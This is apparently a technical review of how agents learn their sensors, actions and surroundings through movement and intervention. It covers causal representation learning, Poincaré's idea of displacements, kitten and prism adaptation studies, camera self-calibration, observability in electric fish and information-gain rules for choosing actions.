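p(x′ | x, e) = sum over actions a of p(x′ | x, a) × p(a | x, e)

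The effects of the actions, p(x′ | x, a), are the same for everyone, but the probabilities of choosing them differ.

Many combinations of effects and probabilities can still fit the data, so Schur's method chooses the one in which the actions' effects are most similar. Suppose the channel changes with probability 0.9 when a viewer presses a button and 0.1 when the viewer does nothing. If one viewer always presses and another never does, the observed probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and the method recovers both effects. But if the most active viewer presses 75% of the time and the least active 25%, the observed probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. The method then returns these as the effects of the two actions, so it underestimates what the button does.

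The theorem excludes the second case by requiring the demonstrators' policies to be *sufficiently scattered*. With two actions, this means that in every state, for each action, some demonstrator always chooses it. The requirement is less extreme with more actions. With three, six demonstrators would be enough if each chose one action 80% of the time, another 20% and the third never, and together they covered all six possible arrangements.

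The learner must also know how many actions there are, and it can recover what they do but not their names. Without further assumptions, the names could differ from one reading to the next, so that "action 1" presses the button in one scene and does nothing in another. Schur proves that the names must match everywhere if the possible readings form one connected space, the effects change continuously across it, and no two actions ever have the same effect. A few labelled actions then fix the names. If the space has several disconnected parts, each part needs its own labels.

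Schur proposes a way to train neural networks on this principle but doesn't test it. The theory also assumes that earlier readings and actions don't help predict the next reading once the present reading and action are known, so it doesn't cover sensors that hide part of the state. It would also fail if each demonstrator had a different camera, because the demonstrator's identity would affect the readings directly.

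### Intervening on hidden causes

*Causal representation learning* tries to recover hidden variables and the causal relations between them. Many of its theorems rely on interventions that change the hidden variables themselves.

Suppose a greenhouse has two hidden variables, sunshine v₁ and temperature v₂ = v₁ + u, where u is heat from other sources, independent of sunshine. Its instruments record an unknown invertible function of both variables. A learner that only watches could use v₁ and u as its variables instead of v₁ and v₂. Because v₁ and u are independent, sunshine would have no causal effect in its model.

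An *imperfect* or *soft* intervention changes how a variable behaves without cutting it off from its causes. If somebody installs a stronger heater, only the distribution of u changes, and both descriptions still fit. A *perfect* or *hard* intervention removes the influence of the variable's causes, such as when a climate-control system sets the temperature at random, whatever the weather. Then v₂ no longer depends on v₁, so u = v₂ − v₁ now depends on v₁. In the description that uses u, the intervention has made two independent variables dependent, which a perfect intervention on one of them can't do.

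von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, develop this idea for arbitrary smooth invertible sensors and causal laws. Their proof compares the probability densities of the readings in different data sets. Any stretching by the sensor cancels in the ratio, as it did in the method that compares an action with doing nothing. If the only difference between two data sets is a perfect intervention on sunshine, then

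(density after the intervention) / (density before) = p̃₁(v₁) / p₁(v₁)

where p₁ and p̃₁ are the distributions of sunshine before and after. The ratio depends only on sunshine, so it helps to isolate that variable.

For temperature, the corresponding ratio also depends on sunshine, because sunshine affected the temperature before the intervention. Comparing two different perfect interventions on temperature removes this dependence, because sunshine doesn't affect temperature under either one. The theorem for any number of variables therefore requires two different perfect interventions on each variable. The learner must know which two data sets share a target, but doesn't need to know which variable it is. With only two variables, one perfect intervention on each is enough if the learner also has undisturbed data. This result also requires that the distributions before and after the interventions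 not match in a special way.

*General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (Varıcı, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) shows that the learner doesn't need to know which interventions share a target if it also has data recorded without interventions. Its algorithm uses *score functions*, the slopes of the log density. Under two perfect interventions on the same variable, these slopes differ only in that variable's direction, whereas under interventions on different variables they usually differ in several. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (2024) shows that one perfect intervention per variable is enough when the sensors are linear.

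Perfect interventions on single variables are hard to arrange when nobody knows what the variables are. In *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025) allow imperfect interventions on several unknown variables at once. They restrict the form of the noise in the causal laws and need many sufficiently different data sets, at least eight even for the greenhouse. They recover the causal graph, but a recovered variable may be mixed with some of its causes. In the greenhouse, the learner would discover that sunshine affects temperature, but its variable for temperature might be a combination of the two.

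*Beyond identifiability* (Lee, Jin and Aragam, 2026) reduces the number of experiments needed when the sensors and causal laws are linear. Each experiment holds several variables constant, and the learner doesn't need to know which ones. For any two variables, each must be held constant in at least one experiment where the other isn't. Four experiments can cover six variables if each variable is held constant in a different pair of experiments. Thirteen experiments can cover 1,000 variables, whereas the number of single-variable experiments needed would grow in proportion to the number of variables. The learner also needs undisturbed data at two noise levels, whose ratio must differ from variable to variable. Unlike most earlier work, the paper also gives guarantees for finite amounts of data.

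| Theorem | Interventions required | Sensor and causal laws |
|---|---|---|
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, two variables | One perfect intervention per variable, plus undisturbed data | Sensor smooth and invertible, laws of any form |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues, any number | Two perfect interventions per variable, in known pairs | The same |
| Varıcı and colleagues | Two perfect interventions per variable, in unknown pairs, plus undisturbed data | The same |
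| Ng and colleagues | Many different changes, which can be imperfect and affect several variables | Sensor smooth and invertible, restricted noise in the laws |
| Lee and colleagues | A number proportional to log d for d variables, each on several variables, plus undisturbed data | Both linear |

A robot's ordinary actions are often imperfect interventions. A push changes a cart's position, but the new position still depends on the old one. To make a perfect intervention, the robot would have to pick up the cart and put it down at a random place.

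Even the strongest results for nonlinear sensors leave each variable with an unknown, possibly nonlinear scale, so a learner can't distinguish a sensor that squares a quantity from one that reports it accurately. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that more interventions of this kind can't remove this ambiguity. Because their measure of causal strength doesn't depend on the scales, a learner can still compare how strongly variables influence each other, but it can't predict the exact result of an intervention in physical units.

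All five theorems in the table also assume that the sensor function is the same in every data set, so they don't cover a learner whose sensor may have changed between experiments.

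## How an agent can discover space and an outside world by moving

The theorems about interventions assume that someone has already arranged the learner's experiments. An agent connected to an unfamiliar body has to begin before any experiments have been set up. It receives one list of numbers and sends out another, without knowing whether an input comes from an eye or a thermometer, or whether an output turns a wheel or closes an eyelid.

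In 1895, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré considered how a mind in this position could acquire the idea of space. When a ball that is blue on one side and red on the other turns, we see red instead of blue. We see the same change when a chemical reaction turns a blue liquid red. We can undo the first change by walking round the ball, but no movement of ours makes the liquid look blue again. Poincaré thought that this is how we distinguish a change of position from a change of state.

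*A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (Laflaquière, Argentieri and colleagues, 2018) breaks this idea into two conditions. A change is *external* if it happens without a motor command, and *compensable* if some motor command restores the original readings. Poincaré called changes that meet both conditions *displacements*. A rigid object can move in three independent ways on a flat table (two slides and a turn) and in six ways in ordinary space (three slides and three turns). An agent that could count the independent kinds of displacement would therefore learn something about the space it lives in.

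To apply the test, the agent only has to notice when two readings are equal. A reversible warp in the sensor doesn't affect this, because equal readings stay equal. Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues give the example of a light sensor near a single lamp in *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*. The sensor's readings depend on how it was built, but they are the same everywhere on a sphere centered on the lamp. The paper proves that two sets of sensors leave exactly the same changes of body and environment undetected if and only if one set's readings are a one-to-one recoding of the other's.

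### Counting the ways to move

Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is There Something Out There?*, turned Poincaré's idea into a procedure. The agent counts the independent directions in which its readings can change under three conditions: m when only its body moves, e when only the environment moves, and b when both move. The number of independent displacements is then

d = m + e − b

This is a standard fact of linear algebra. If the body and the environment can produce some of the same changes in the readings, adding m and e counts those changes twice, while b counts them once.

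Suppose a head turns in the middle of a round room with two lamps on the wall, and its readings depend only on the direction of each lamp relative to the head. Turning the head shifts both directions by the same amount, so m = 1. The lamps can move separately, so e = 2. Moving the head and lamps together produces no change in the readings that moving the lamps alone couldn't produce, so b = 2 and d = 1. The one displacement is a rotation of both lamps together, which the head can undo by turning with them. If only one lamp moves, no turn of the head restores all the readings. The agent would have to consider that lamp's readings alone to recognize the change as a movement.

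Two simulations applied the formula to more complicated bodies:

| Independent changes in the readings | Head with three lights | Virtual rat |
|---|---|---|
| Only the body moves (m) | 9 | 14 |
| Only the environment moves (e) | 6 | 27 |
| Both move (b) | 12 | 35 |
| Displacements (d) | 3 | 6 |

The head in Laflaquière and colleagues' study has two eyes, each with 20 light-sensitive cells. The head and each eye can turn about three axes, which gives 9 angles in total. Three lights move on a sphere around the head, so each light's position has two coordinates. The head can turn but can't move to another place, so the only movements it can compensate for are rotations of the whole scene about three axes.

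Philipona and colleagues' rat has eyes, ears and whiskers, and its environment consists of nine lights that move freely in three dimensions. The program that controls the rat receives 300 numbers, which are random mixtures of 90 sensor signals, and sends out 300 more, which mix together 16 controls for the head and eyes. The program finds only 14 independent effects of these controls because each eye's pupil and eyelids both regulate how much light enters. It also finds six independent displacements, which match the three translations and three rotations of ordinary space, and works out which commands produce them. Random commands move the rat's head and eyes in an uncoordinated way and open and close its eyelids, while the commands for these displacements move the head as a rigid whole.

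Of the rat's 14 body dimensions, 8 have no counterpart in the environment, which matches three angles and one light control per eye. Of the environment's 27 dimensions, 21 have no counterpart in the body, and it takes 21 numbers to describe how nine points are arranged relative to each other. These counts suggest a division into the state of the sensors, the arrangement of the world and the position of the sensors relative to the world, but they don't show how to make that division. Philipona and colleagues left open whether an agent could identify the joints of its own body or the objects around it.

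The procedure also needs readings rich enough to reveal every change in the environment while the body is still. It needs periods when the environment is still, which the agent could look for by repeating an earlier command and checking whether the earlier readings return. The movements must be small, because the formula treats the relation between movements and readings as linear. In Laflaquière and colleagues' simulation, a linear method worked well for movements of up to a millionth of a degree and got steadily worse for larger ones. A nonlinear method that also adjusted the movements so that the readings varied more evenly worked up to about a tenth of a degree.

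### What the number leaves open

Even a correct count doesn't determine what kind of space the agent is in. The head with three lights finds three displacements, and so would a robot that slides and turns on a flat table. To tell these cases apart, the agent can check whether the order of two movements matters. Two slides across a table have the same result in either order, but two rotations about different axes usually don't. For example, tipping a book forwards and then sideways leaves it facing a different way than tipping it sideways and then forwards. Philipona and colleagues reported early success with a mathematical version of this check, which would let the program distinguish slides from turns.

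The count can also include changes that aren't spatial. Suppose the rat's nine lights could dim together. The rat could compensate by opening both pupils, so this change would meet Poincaré's conditions. With e = 28 and the other counts unchanged, the formula would give 7 dimensions. *Learning agent's spatial configuration from sensorimotor invariants* (2018) proposes searching only for transformations that both the agent and the objects around it can perform. This would exclude movements such as crossing the eyes, but it would still allow dimming, since the lights can dim and the pupils can produce the same effect. The order test would also help, because dimming the lights before or after a movement gives the same result, while for every slide or turn in ordinary space there is some other movement where the order matters. The agent could therefore separate the seventh dimension from the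 other six, but it would need another reason to conclude that brightness isn't part of space.

### When the readings change by themselves

Laflaquière, Hemion and colleagues (2018), in *Grounding Perception*, ask how an agent could come to believe that an environment exists. Their simulated agent has one motor, which turns a sensor that measures the distance to a wall. While the wall stays still, each motor position gives the same reading every time. The agent can predict and control everything it experiences, so it has no reason to assume that anything exists outside it.

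This changes when the wall can move. For example, if the wall is 1 metre away, the sensor reads 1 when it faces the wall and 2 when it turns by 60 degrees. If the wall moves back to 2 metres, these readings become 2 and 4. Turning can change the agent's reading from 1 to 2 in the first situation or from 2 to 4 in the second, but it can't change one situation into the other.

In the simulation, the agent turns at random while the wall occasionally jumps to another of 15 positions. The method has three steps:

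- Divide the recorded pairs of motor position and reading into 430 small clusters.
- Count how often each cluster follows each other cluster. This gives a graph, with clusters as points and transitions as links.
- Split the graph into parts that have frequent links inside them and rare links between them.

The parts matched the 15 wall positions, although some pairs of motor position and reading fitted more than one position. The agent can use the graph to predict the results of its own turns. Its motor can't cause a jump from one part to another, so the agent treats such a jump as an external change. The method fails if the wall moves as often as the agent does, because links between parts are then as frequent as links inside them.

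However, a change that the agent can't control may come from the agent's own body. Suppose the wall stays at 1 metre but a fault in the sensor doubles every reading. The readings at the two angles change from 1 and 2 to 2 and 4, exactly as if the wall had moved to 2 metres. The agent would wrongly record an external change.

Poincaré's test doesn't immediately reveal the mistake, even if the agent can also drive. If the wall has really moved back by a metre, driving forward a metre restores the original readings at every angle. If the sensor is faulty, driving forward half a metre does the same. The two cases differ when the agent then drives another 0.1 metres towards the wall. The reading straight ahead should fall from 1 to 0.9, but the faulty sensor, now 0.4 metres from the wall, reports 0.8. So compensation is better evidence of a change in position if it restores the effects of later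 movements as well as the current readings. Even then, the agent couldn't rule out that the wall moved and its wheels became twice as effective at the same moment.

### Finding the layout of unknown sensors

Another simulation by Laflaquière and colleagues separates regularities in the sensor from regularities in the world. A camera sees 10 by 10 pixels, divided into four square patches, and can move in eight directions. When it moves right by the width of a patch, the contents of the right-hand patch appear in the left-hand one. The agent can learn this in any scene. In scenes with white squares on a black background, it also learns that a vertical edge usually stays in view when the camera moves up or down. That regularity disappears when the scenes contain only random noise, but the shifts between patches remain.

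This puts into practice the requirement that the sensor function stay the same when the world changes. It works only if the agent sees sufficiently different worlds. An agent that had only seen vertical stripes could easily conclude that its camera can't detect vertical movement.

David Pierce and Benjamin Kuipers studied a more ambitious version of the problem in *Map Learning with Uninterpreted Sensors and Effectors* (1997). Their simulated robot has a ring of distance sensors and several other sensors, but its learning program isn't told which is which or how they are arranged. The program first groups sensors whose readings behave similarly. Within a group, it places sensors close together if their readings usually agree, which reproduces the ring. It then tries random motor commands, averages the effect of each on the pattern of readings, and finds the main types of effect, which correspond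 to turning on the spot and moving forwards or backwards. The program can then use these motions to learn to follow walls and to map places and the paths between them.

The first step assumes an environment in which neighbouring sensors usually detect parts of the same surface. It would work less well in a forest of thin, scattered poles. Similarity between readings also doesn't reveal whether the sensors run clockwise or anticlockwise round the ring, but a mirrored layout is harmless if the program learns the effects of its motors in that same layout.

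### A warped map of a square room

Warutumo and wa Maina (2025), in *Perceptual Distortions and Autonomous Representation Learning in a Minimal Robotic System*, simulated a robot with sixteen distance sensors and a compass in a square room 10 metres wide. The robot moved at random, changing its wheel speeds every five seconds. As in Pierce and Kuipers' approach, neighbouring sensors tended to give related readings.

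Warutumo and wa Maina compared the robot's positions with its readings to see how the sensors distort space. Straight lines in the room became curves in the space of readings, and the cells of a regular grid became stretched or compressed. The readings still preserved some of the room's structure. A clustering method found four groups among readings taken with nearly the same compass heading, and the points in each group tended to lie near the same wall. Similar readings mostly came from nearby places when there was no noise, but often came from places far apart when there was.

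The warping alone just relabels the readings, which does no harm as long as each position and heading still gives its own set of readings. Noise is more serious because it makes different places look alike. The compass supplies information that the distance sensors can't. A square room looks the same after a quarter turn, so a robot with only a ring of evenly spaced distance sensors would confuse each place with three others.

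The results are evidence that the sensor readings contain enough structure to learn from. They don't support the paper's claim that the robot learned to navigate, because the robot never tried to reach a goal and the researchers produced the maps afterwards, using true positions that the sensors didn't provide.

### What a watcher and an actor can distinguish

The biologist Jakob von Uexküll used the word *Umwelt* for the part of the world that an animal can perceive and affect. A bee and a person in the same meadow have different Umwelten. *The Umwelt of an Embodied Agent* (Ay and Löhr, 2018) defines this concept mathematically. It calls hidden states *sensorily equivalent* if no sequence of actions lets the agent tell them apart. The agent's Umwelt consists of the distinctions that depend only on which class of equivalent states the world is in. Each distinction corresponds to a set of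 classes, so three classes give 2³ = 8 distinctions, including the trivial ones that correspond to no classes and to all of them. For infinitely many states, the paper represents the distinctions by a *σ-algebra*, a collection of sets that also contains the complement of each member and the union of any sequence of members.

They give an example with five states and a passive observer whose sensor reports 0 or 1:

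| State | Reading | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 2 or 3, equally likely |
| 2 | Always 0 | 4 |
| 3 | Always 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 4 |
| 5 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 5 |

If the world starts in state 1, the first reading is random. The world then moves to state 2 or 3, which determines the second reading, but the observer doesn't know which state it is in, so this reading looks random too. The whole sequence looks like a series of coin tosses, just as it would from state 4 or 5. The observer can therefore distinguish three classes: state 2, state 3, and the other three states together. Somebody who knew the transition law would also separate state 1 from states 4 and 5, because it leads to different states.

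Now suppose the observer gains an action that freezes the world in its current state. If the world starts in state 1, the agent can wait one step and then freeze it in state 2 or 3, and the next ten readings will all be the same. If the world starts in state 4, ten identical readings have a probability of only 1 in 512. The agent can now distinguish state 1 from state 4, but it still can't distinguish state 4 from state 5.

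Extra actions can split classes of equivalent states but never merge them, because equivalent states have to match under every sequence of actions. This definition assumes that the agent could restart many times from the same state. In a single life, one test may make another impossible. For example, striking a match shows whether it was dry but also uses it up. Ay and Löhr point out that a passive observer can have a rich Umwelt, while an agent that acts without sensors has none, because it can't detect any difference its actions make.

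Ay and Löhr also prove that, under certain continuity and compactness conditions, an agent can replace the true transition law with one that uses only the agent's own distinctions and still predicts every reading correctly. In the example, the passive observer could assume that state 1 behaves like state 4, and its predictions would stay correct as long as it only watches. But once it gains the freezing action, its simplified law predicts random readings where the real ones are all the same.

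### Kittens on a carousel

Animals also have to learn how their movements change what they see. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether animals need to make these movements themselves. They kept pairs of kittens in the dark except for sessions in a striped, round chamber. One kitten walked around in a harness attached to a bar. The other sat at the opposite end in a small gondola that copied the first kitten's movements, so both saw similar things.

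After about 30 hours on average, the active kittens put out their paws when lowered towards a surface, blinked at approaching objects, and avoided the deep side of a *visual cliff*, a sheet of glass over an apparent drop. The passive kittens didn't reliably do these things, but they recovered after about two days of moving freely in the light. Held and Hein concluded that normal visual control of movement depends on experiencing the visual changes that one's own movements cause.

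Critics have questioned this conclusion. The passive kittens may have paid less attention to a view they couldn't influence. Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens could learn to avoid the deep side without walking around, if they had interesting moving objects to watch. The passive kittens may also have learned to ignore what they saw, because the small movements they could make in the gondola had no effect on where they went. The tests required a kitten to respond with its paws or eyelids, or to choose where to walk, so a failure doesn't prove that it couldn't see depth.

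In a later experiment by Hein, Held and Gower, each kitten used one eye while it moved actively and the other while an apparatus moved it. The kittens could then guide their movements with the first eye but not the second. This makes a general lack of interest or fitness a less likely explanation and supports a role for self-produced movement, although the kittens may still have paid more attention while walking.

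### Which sense does a prism change?

Prism glasses allow a more direct test of calibration in adults. If the prisms shift the whole view to one side, a person reaching for a cup misses it at first. With practice the person reaches accurately, but then misses in the opposite direction after taking the glasses off. The world stayed the same throughout, so the person must have adjusted to a change in the sensor function.

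In a 1958 study, Held and Hein had people look at one hand through a prism. Some moved the hand themselves, while others had it moved by an apparatus. Only the first group adapted. But in 1963, Hans Wallach and colleagues found that people could adapt by standing still and looking at their own legs through a prism, probably because the legs looked displaced from where they felt them to be. Self-produced movement therefore isn't always necessary for calibration. The learner needs some evidence that its senses disagree, and its own movements provide plenty, because when it moves, it expects to see a particular result.

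A disagreement between two senses doesn't reveal which one has changed. If the prism shifts the view by 10 degrees, a person can correct the seen direction of the cup by 10 degrees, correct the felt position of the arm instead, or divide the correction between them. Any of these lets the hand reach the cup. But if the person then closes their eyes and points at a sound, the hand will miss only if the felt position of the arm has changed.

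Charles Harris ran this kind of test in the early 1960s. People who had adapted to a prism using one hand made similar errors when they pointed with that hand at sounds and at things they could see, but made hardly any errors with the other hand. Adapting had mostly changed where they felt their arm was, even though the prism was in front of their eyes. Later experiments found that vision changes too, and that the relative size of the two changes depends on what people can see and do while they adapt.

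## Choosing movements that resolve ambiguity

Pointing at a sound with closed eyes can reveal which sense a prism has changed, because the possible explanations predict different errors. *Active sensing* means choosing actions for which rival hypotheses predict different readings.

Suppose a camera sees a box that could be 4 metres away, or twice as large and 8 metres away. From one position, the box fills the same part of the picture in either case. If the camera moves 1 metre sideways, the direction of the box shifts by arctan(1/4), or 14.0 degrees, in the first case and by arctan(1/8), or 7.1 degrees, in the second. Turning the camera on the spot would not distinguish the two cases, because it shifts the box by the same angle in both.

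This calculation depends on knowing the length of the step. If the step were 2 metres, a box 8 metres away would also shift by 14.0 degrees. Multiplying every distance, object size and step by the same number leaves the images unchanged, so more steps of unknown length can't determine the overall scale. The learner can still plan a path round the box by measuring everything in its own steps. It needs the true scale only to use a measurement in metres, such as the width of a doorway, and one such measurement fixes the scale of the whole scene.

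### Calibrating a camera by moving it

The box example also assumes that the camera measures angles correctly. If the lens is unknown, the right movements can reveal both its properties and the layout of the scene. Engineers call this *self-calibration* because it doesn't require a printed test pattern.

A camera that turns on the spot until its first view returns must have turned 360 degrees, which shows how wide an angle its picture covers. But turning does not reveal distances. If a camera moves without ever turning, we can double its focal length, which magnifies the picture, and also double all distances along its line of sight, and every image stays the same. A short corridor therefore looks identical to a long one seen through a stronger lens. The two corridors differ in shape as well as size, because the long one is no wider, and a learner that chooses the wrong explanation will mispredict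 what it sees when it turns.

*Critical Motions for Auto-Calibration* reports that 8 images can be enough to calibrate a camera if one of its internal parameters stays constant, even if the parameter's value is unknown. This fails for *critical motions*, such as moving without turning, which leave more than one solution.

Lens distortion also has critical motions, such as driving straight ahead. Zhuang, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Degeneracy in Self-Calibration Revisited and a Deep Learning Solution for Uncalibrated SLAM*, prove that two images from before and after a pure forward movement fit infinitely many combinations of lens distortion and scene depth, including one with no distortion. As the camera moves forward, every point moves directly away from the centre of the picture. A lens with radial distortion, such as a fisheye, also shifts points towards or away from the centre, so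 an error in the estimated depth can compensate for an error in the estimated distortion.

To see how, let r be a point's distance from the centre of the picture, and suppose that r(1 + λr²) is its distance after correcting for the lens. A forward step of length 1 multiplies the corrected distance of a point at depth Z by Z/(Z − 1). Suppose a point moves from r = 0.4 to r = 0.5:

- With no distortion (λ = 0), the distance grows by a factor of 1.25, so the point was 5 steps away.
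- With λ = 0.5, the corrected distances are 0.432 and 0.5625. The factor is about 1.30, so the point was about 4.3 steps away.

Every point has its own unknown depth, so the same adjustment works for the whole picture. A sideways step would help separate the two explanations. Without distortion, the step moves each point in the picture horizontally. A distorting lens also makes most points drift up or down, and no choice of depths can produce that drift.

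Zhuang and colleagues tested a geometric calibration method on 100 pairs of frames from a car driving almost straight ahead. The method estimated the car's movement with fairly small errors, but its estimates of the lens distortion were unstable. A neural network they had trained on about 300,000 street images with artificial distortion gave more accurate distortion estimates from single images. The network doesn't need movement because it relies on what streets usually look like. If the edge of a building looks curved, for example, the lens is the likely cause, but on a street of curved buildings the network could mistake the buildings' shape for distortion.

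*AlignDiff* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar approach for more complicated lenses. Its network takes several images and estimates the direction from which light reached each patch of each image, so it can describe uneven distortions that don't fit a simple formula. Its training included simulated distortions from more than 3,000 real lens designs, and it receives information about lines in the images as an additional clue.

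Xie and colleagues report that this reduces the error in the estimated directions by about 8.2 degrees, but don't say which method they are comparing it with. The number matches the average difference between AlignDiff and RayDiffusion, an earlier method that assumes a lens without distortion, on types of object that were not in the training data. AlignDiff's average error on these was 6.1 degrees and RayDiffusion's was 14.3. On video from a pair of camera glasses, AlignDiff's error was much larger, between 13.8 and 24.9 degrees depending on the number of images, but still smaller than RayDiffusion's, which was between 28.4 and 45.6.

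These errors include mistakes about both where the camera was pointing and the lens, so they don't measure calibration alone. Adding images didn't reduce them. On the new types of object, the error rose from 4.6 degrees with two images to 8.2 with eight, perhaps because it is harder to relate many viewpoints to the first one. Xie and colleagues warn that the estimates may become unstable outdoors because scale is ambiguous.

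### Sensors that need movement

Some sensors respond only to change, unlike a camera, which still produces a picture when it stands still. The weakly electric fish *Eigenmannia virescens* uses vision and its electric sense to stay close to a moving refuge. As it does so, it also makes rapid forward and backward movements that don't seem to help it stay in place, and it makes more of them in the dark. Sontag, Biswas and Cowan (2022), in *An observability result related to active sensing*, suggest that the fish needs these movements to know where it is. If its receptors detect only how fast a stimulus changes, a motionless fish gets a reading of zero wherever it is.

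A nonlinear system is called *observable* if, for any two different states, some sequence of actions eventually leads to different readings. In a linear system, the choice of actions doesn't affect whether two states can be told apart, because an action adds the same amount to the readings from every starting state. In a nonlinear system, two states may give the same readings under one sequence of actions but different readings under another.

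The model of the fish has a position x, a velocity v and a swimming effort u:

rate of change of x = v

rate of change of v = −v + u

reading = γ(x) × v

Here γ(x) is the slope of the stimulus at x, meaning how quickly the stimulus changes with position. Suppose γ(x) = x. A fish at x = 1 with velocity 1 and a fish at x = 2 with velocity 0.5 both get a reading of 1. If each suddenly speeds up by 0.1, the first fish's reading rises by 0.1 and the second's by 0.2. The size of the change gives the slope of the stimulus, and therefore the fish's position.

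Sontag and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of smooth stimuli, the system is observable exactly when γ isn't periodic. If the refuge had identical, evenly spaced stripes, a fish one stripe further along would always get the same readings. A constant slope also counts as periodic, so a stimulus that rises steadily across the refuge would reveal the fish's velocity but not its position.

Engineers often replace a nonlinear system with a linear approximation around the state they want to maintain. They then design the part that estimates the state and the part that chooses actions separately. Designing them separately is optimal for linear systems with Gaussian noise, but it doesn't work for the fish because, near a resting state, the approximate sensor reading depends only on velocity and contains no information about position.

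For the same reason, no controller that relies only on these readings can bring the fish to rest at one particular place. The reading is zero wherever the fish stops, so a controller that lets it rest in one place would also let it rest in any other. The fish has to keep moving to know its position, even though its task is to stay in place.

The theorem shows that informative movements exist, but Sontag and colleagues don't establish which ones are good enough in practice. The theorem also assumes that the law of motion and the stimulus are known and that the readings have no noise, so it doesn't show that the fish could learn how its own sensor works.

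### Which action is most informative?

A standard rule for choosing between informative actions is to take the one with the highest *expected information gain*. We measure the learner's uncertainty by its entropy H, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over the probabilities p of all its hypotheses. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty has an entropy of zero. For an action a,

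gain(a) = H(present belief) − average of H(belief after the reading)

The average covers all the readings that the action might produce, weighted by how likely the learner thinks they are.

Suppose the box is equally likely to be 4 or 8 metres away, and the camera measures angles with Gaussian error of standard deviation 2.7 degrees. To keep the calculation simple, the learner records only whether the shift is closer to the angle it expects at 4 metres or at 8 metres.

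- After a sideways step of 1 metre, the expected shifts are 14.0 and 7.1 degrees, and the learner picks the right one 90% of the time. Either result leaves it 90% sure of one hypothesis, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.
- After a step of 10 centimetres, the expected shifts are 1.4 and 0.7 degrees. The learner is right only about 55% of the time, and the gain is less than 0.01 bits.
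- Turning on the spot gives a gain of zero.

The action with the least predictable result may not be the most informative. If the camera points at a lamp that flickers at random, the learner can't predict the next reading. But both hypotheses about the box predict the same random flicker, so the reading provides no information about the distance.

### When the true distortion is missing from the list

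The rule compares only the hypotheses the learner already has. Suppose the box is 4 metres away, but the lens halves every angle, which neither hypothesis allows for. After a sideways step of 1 metre, the box appears to shift by about 7.0 degrees instead of 14.0. This favours the wrong distance, 8 metres, by about 29 to 1. After five such steps, the odds typically exceed 20 million to 1. The learner then expects to gain almost nothing from further steps, so it may stop investigating.

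Turning the camera by a known angle of 30 degrees would expose the mistake. Both hypotheses predict that the box will shift by 30 degrees in the picture, but it would shift by only 15. The rule, however, assigns this turn a value of zero because both hypotheses make the same prediction. A learner whose hypotheses may all be wrong should therefore sometimes test a prediction that they share.

The learner could also include an unknown magnification of angles among its hypotheses from the start. The rule would then favour the turn, since its result depends on the magnification. The turn would show that the lens halves angles, and the sideways step would then give the correct distance of 4 metres. But the learner's hypotheses could still omit some other distortion, so it would need to test the predictions they share.

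### Can a passive learner catch up?

Someone looking out of a train window sees the view from many positions without choosing any of them. Achille and Soatto (2022), in *On the Learnability of Physical Concepts*, argue that such a passive learner can in principle match an active one. They consider the set of all data that sensors could ever record from an object. Identifying the object depends on whether the learner's data eventually cover this set, not on whether the learner chose them.

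Choosing what to observe can save a great deal of time. In twenty questions, a player who halves the possibilities with each question can distinguish about a million (2²⁰) objects. Achille and Soatto compare this player with someone who listens to the answers to every question in English, in alphabetical order. The listener eventually gets the same information but takes vastly longer.

Passive data may also never cover enough of the environment. A camera that never moves can't see what is behind a cupboard, and an object may be too far away to show up in the picture. An active learner can move around the cupboard or closer to the object. It can also return to the same view several times and average the readings to reduce noise.

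An active learner is also harder to deceive. A recording of someone's face might fool a security system that always performs the same check. If the system asks the person to turn their head or changes the lighting, the forger has to produce a new image to match. Achille and Soatto argue that a forger will eventually fail against a suitable series of such tests, but that nobody can know when this point has come.

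They also claim that one finite series of viewpoints, lighting conditions and other controls can distinguish every object in a collection from every other, provided the objects are distinguishable at all. This can be true only for a finite collection, because a digital camera can produce only finitely many different recordings of a given length. In an infinite collection, some objects would have to share a recording, though a series chosen for any two of them could still distinguish that pair.

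It is less clear whether an active learner can know that it has enough data. Achille and Soatto write that an active learner, unlike a passive one, can monitor whether its observations are varied enough. But they also write that nobody can verify whether a data set is sufficient without already knowing the right answer. The two statements are compatible if "monitor" means only that the learner can keep track of what it has tried and keep testing. It can't rule out that an untried action would contradict its model.

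They claim that acting has no benefit for sound. In their model, sounds add together, so a recording that includes the learner's own sound contains nothing new about the other sources. But the model treats echoes as noise, and bats use echoes to locate objects, so the result doesn't apply to echolocation.

### Robots that learn where to look

Even a large information gain may be useless for the task. *Active perception and disentangled representations allow continual, episodic zero and few-shot learning* (Rawlinson and Kowadlo, 2026) describes a small text-based world where this matters. The learner plays a mouse that meets an object in a garden and knows only its general type, such as "maybe edible object". It can ask questions for up to ten steps before it eats the object, approaches it, hides or runs away. A language model answers the questions and determines the rewards, so the experiment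 doesn't involve a physical sensor.

Suppose the object is equally likely to be a tomato or a fly agaric, a poisonous red mushroom. Eating the tomato earns one point and eating the mushroom loses one, so eating without asking earns nothing on average. Asking whether the object is red doesn't help, because both are red. A question that separates the two raises the average to half a point, because the mouse can eat the tomato and leave the mushroom. If the object were equally likely to be a tomato or a carrot, asking about its colour would provide one bit of information but wouldn't increase the reward, because both are edible.

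Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make a similar point about robots that search for objects in *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors*. A robot that only tries to reduce its uncertainty may inspect the hidden back of a shelf as readily as a drawer, even if the toy it needs is much more likely to be in the drawer. Their method, AAWR, rewards success at the task instead.

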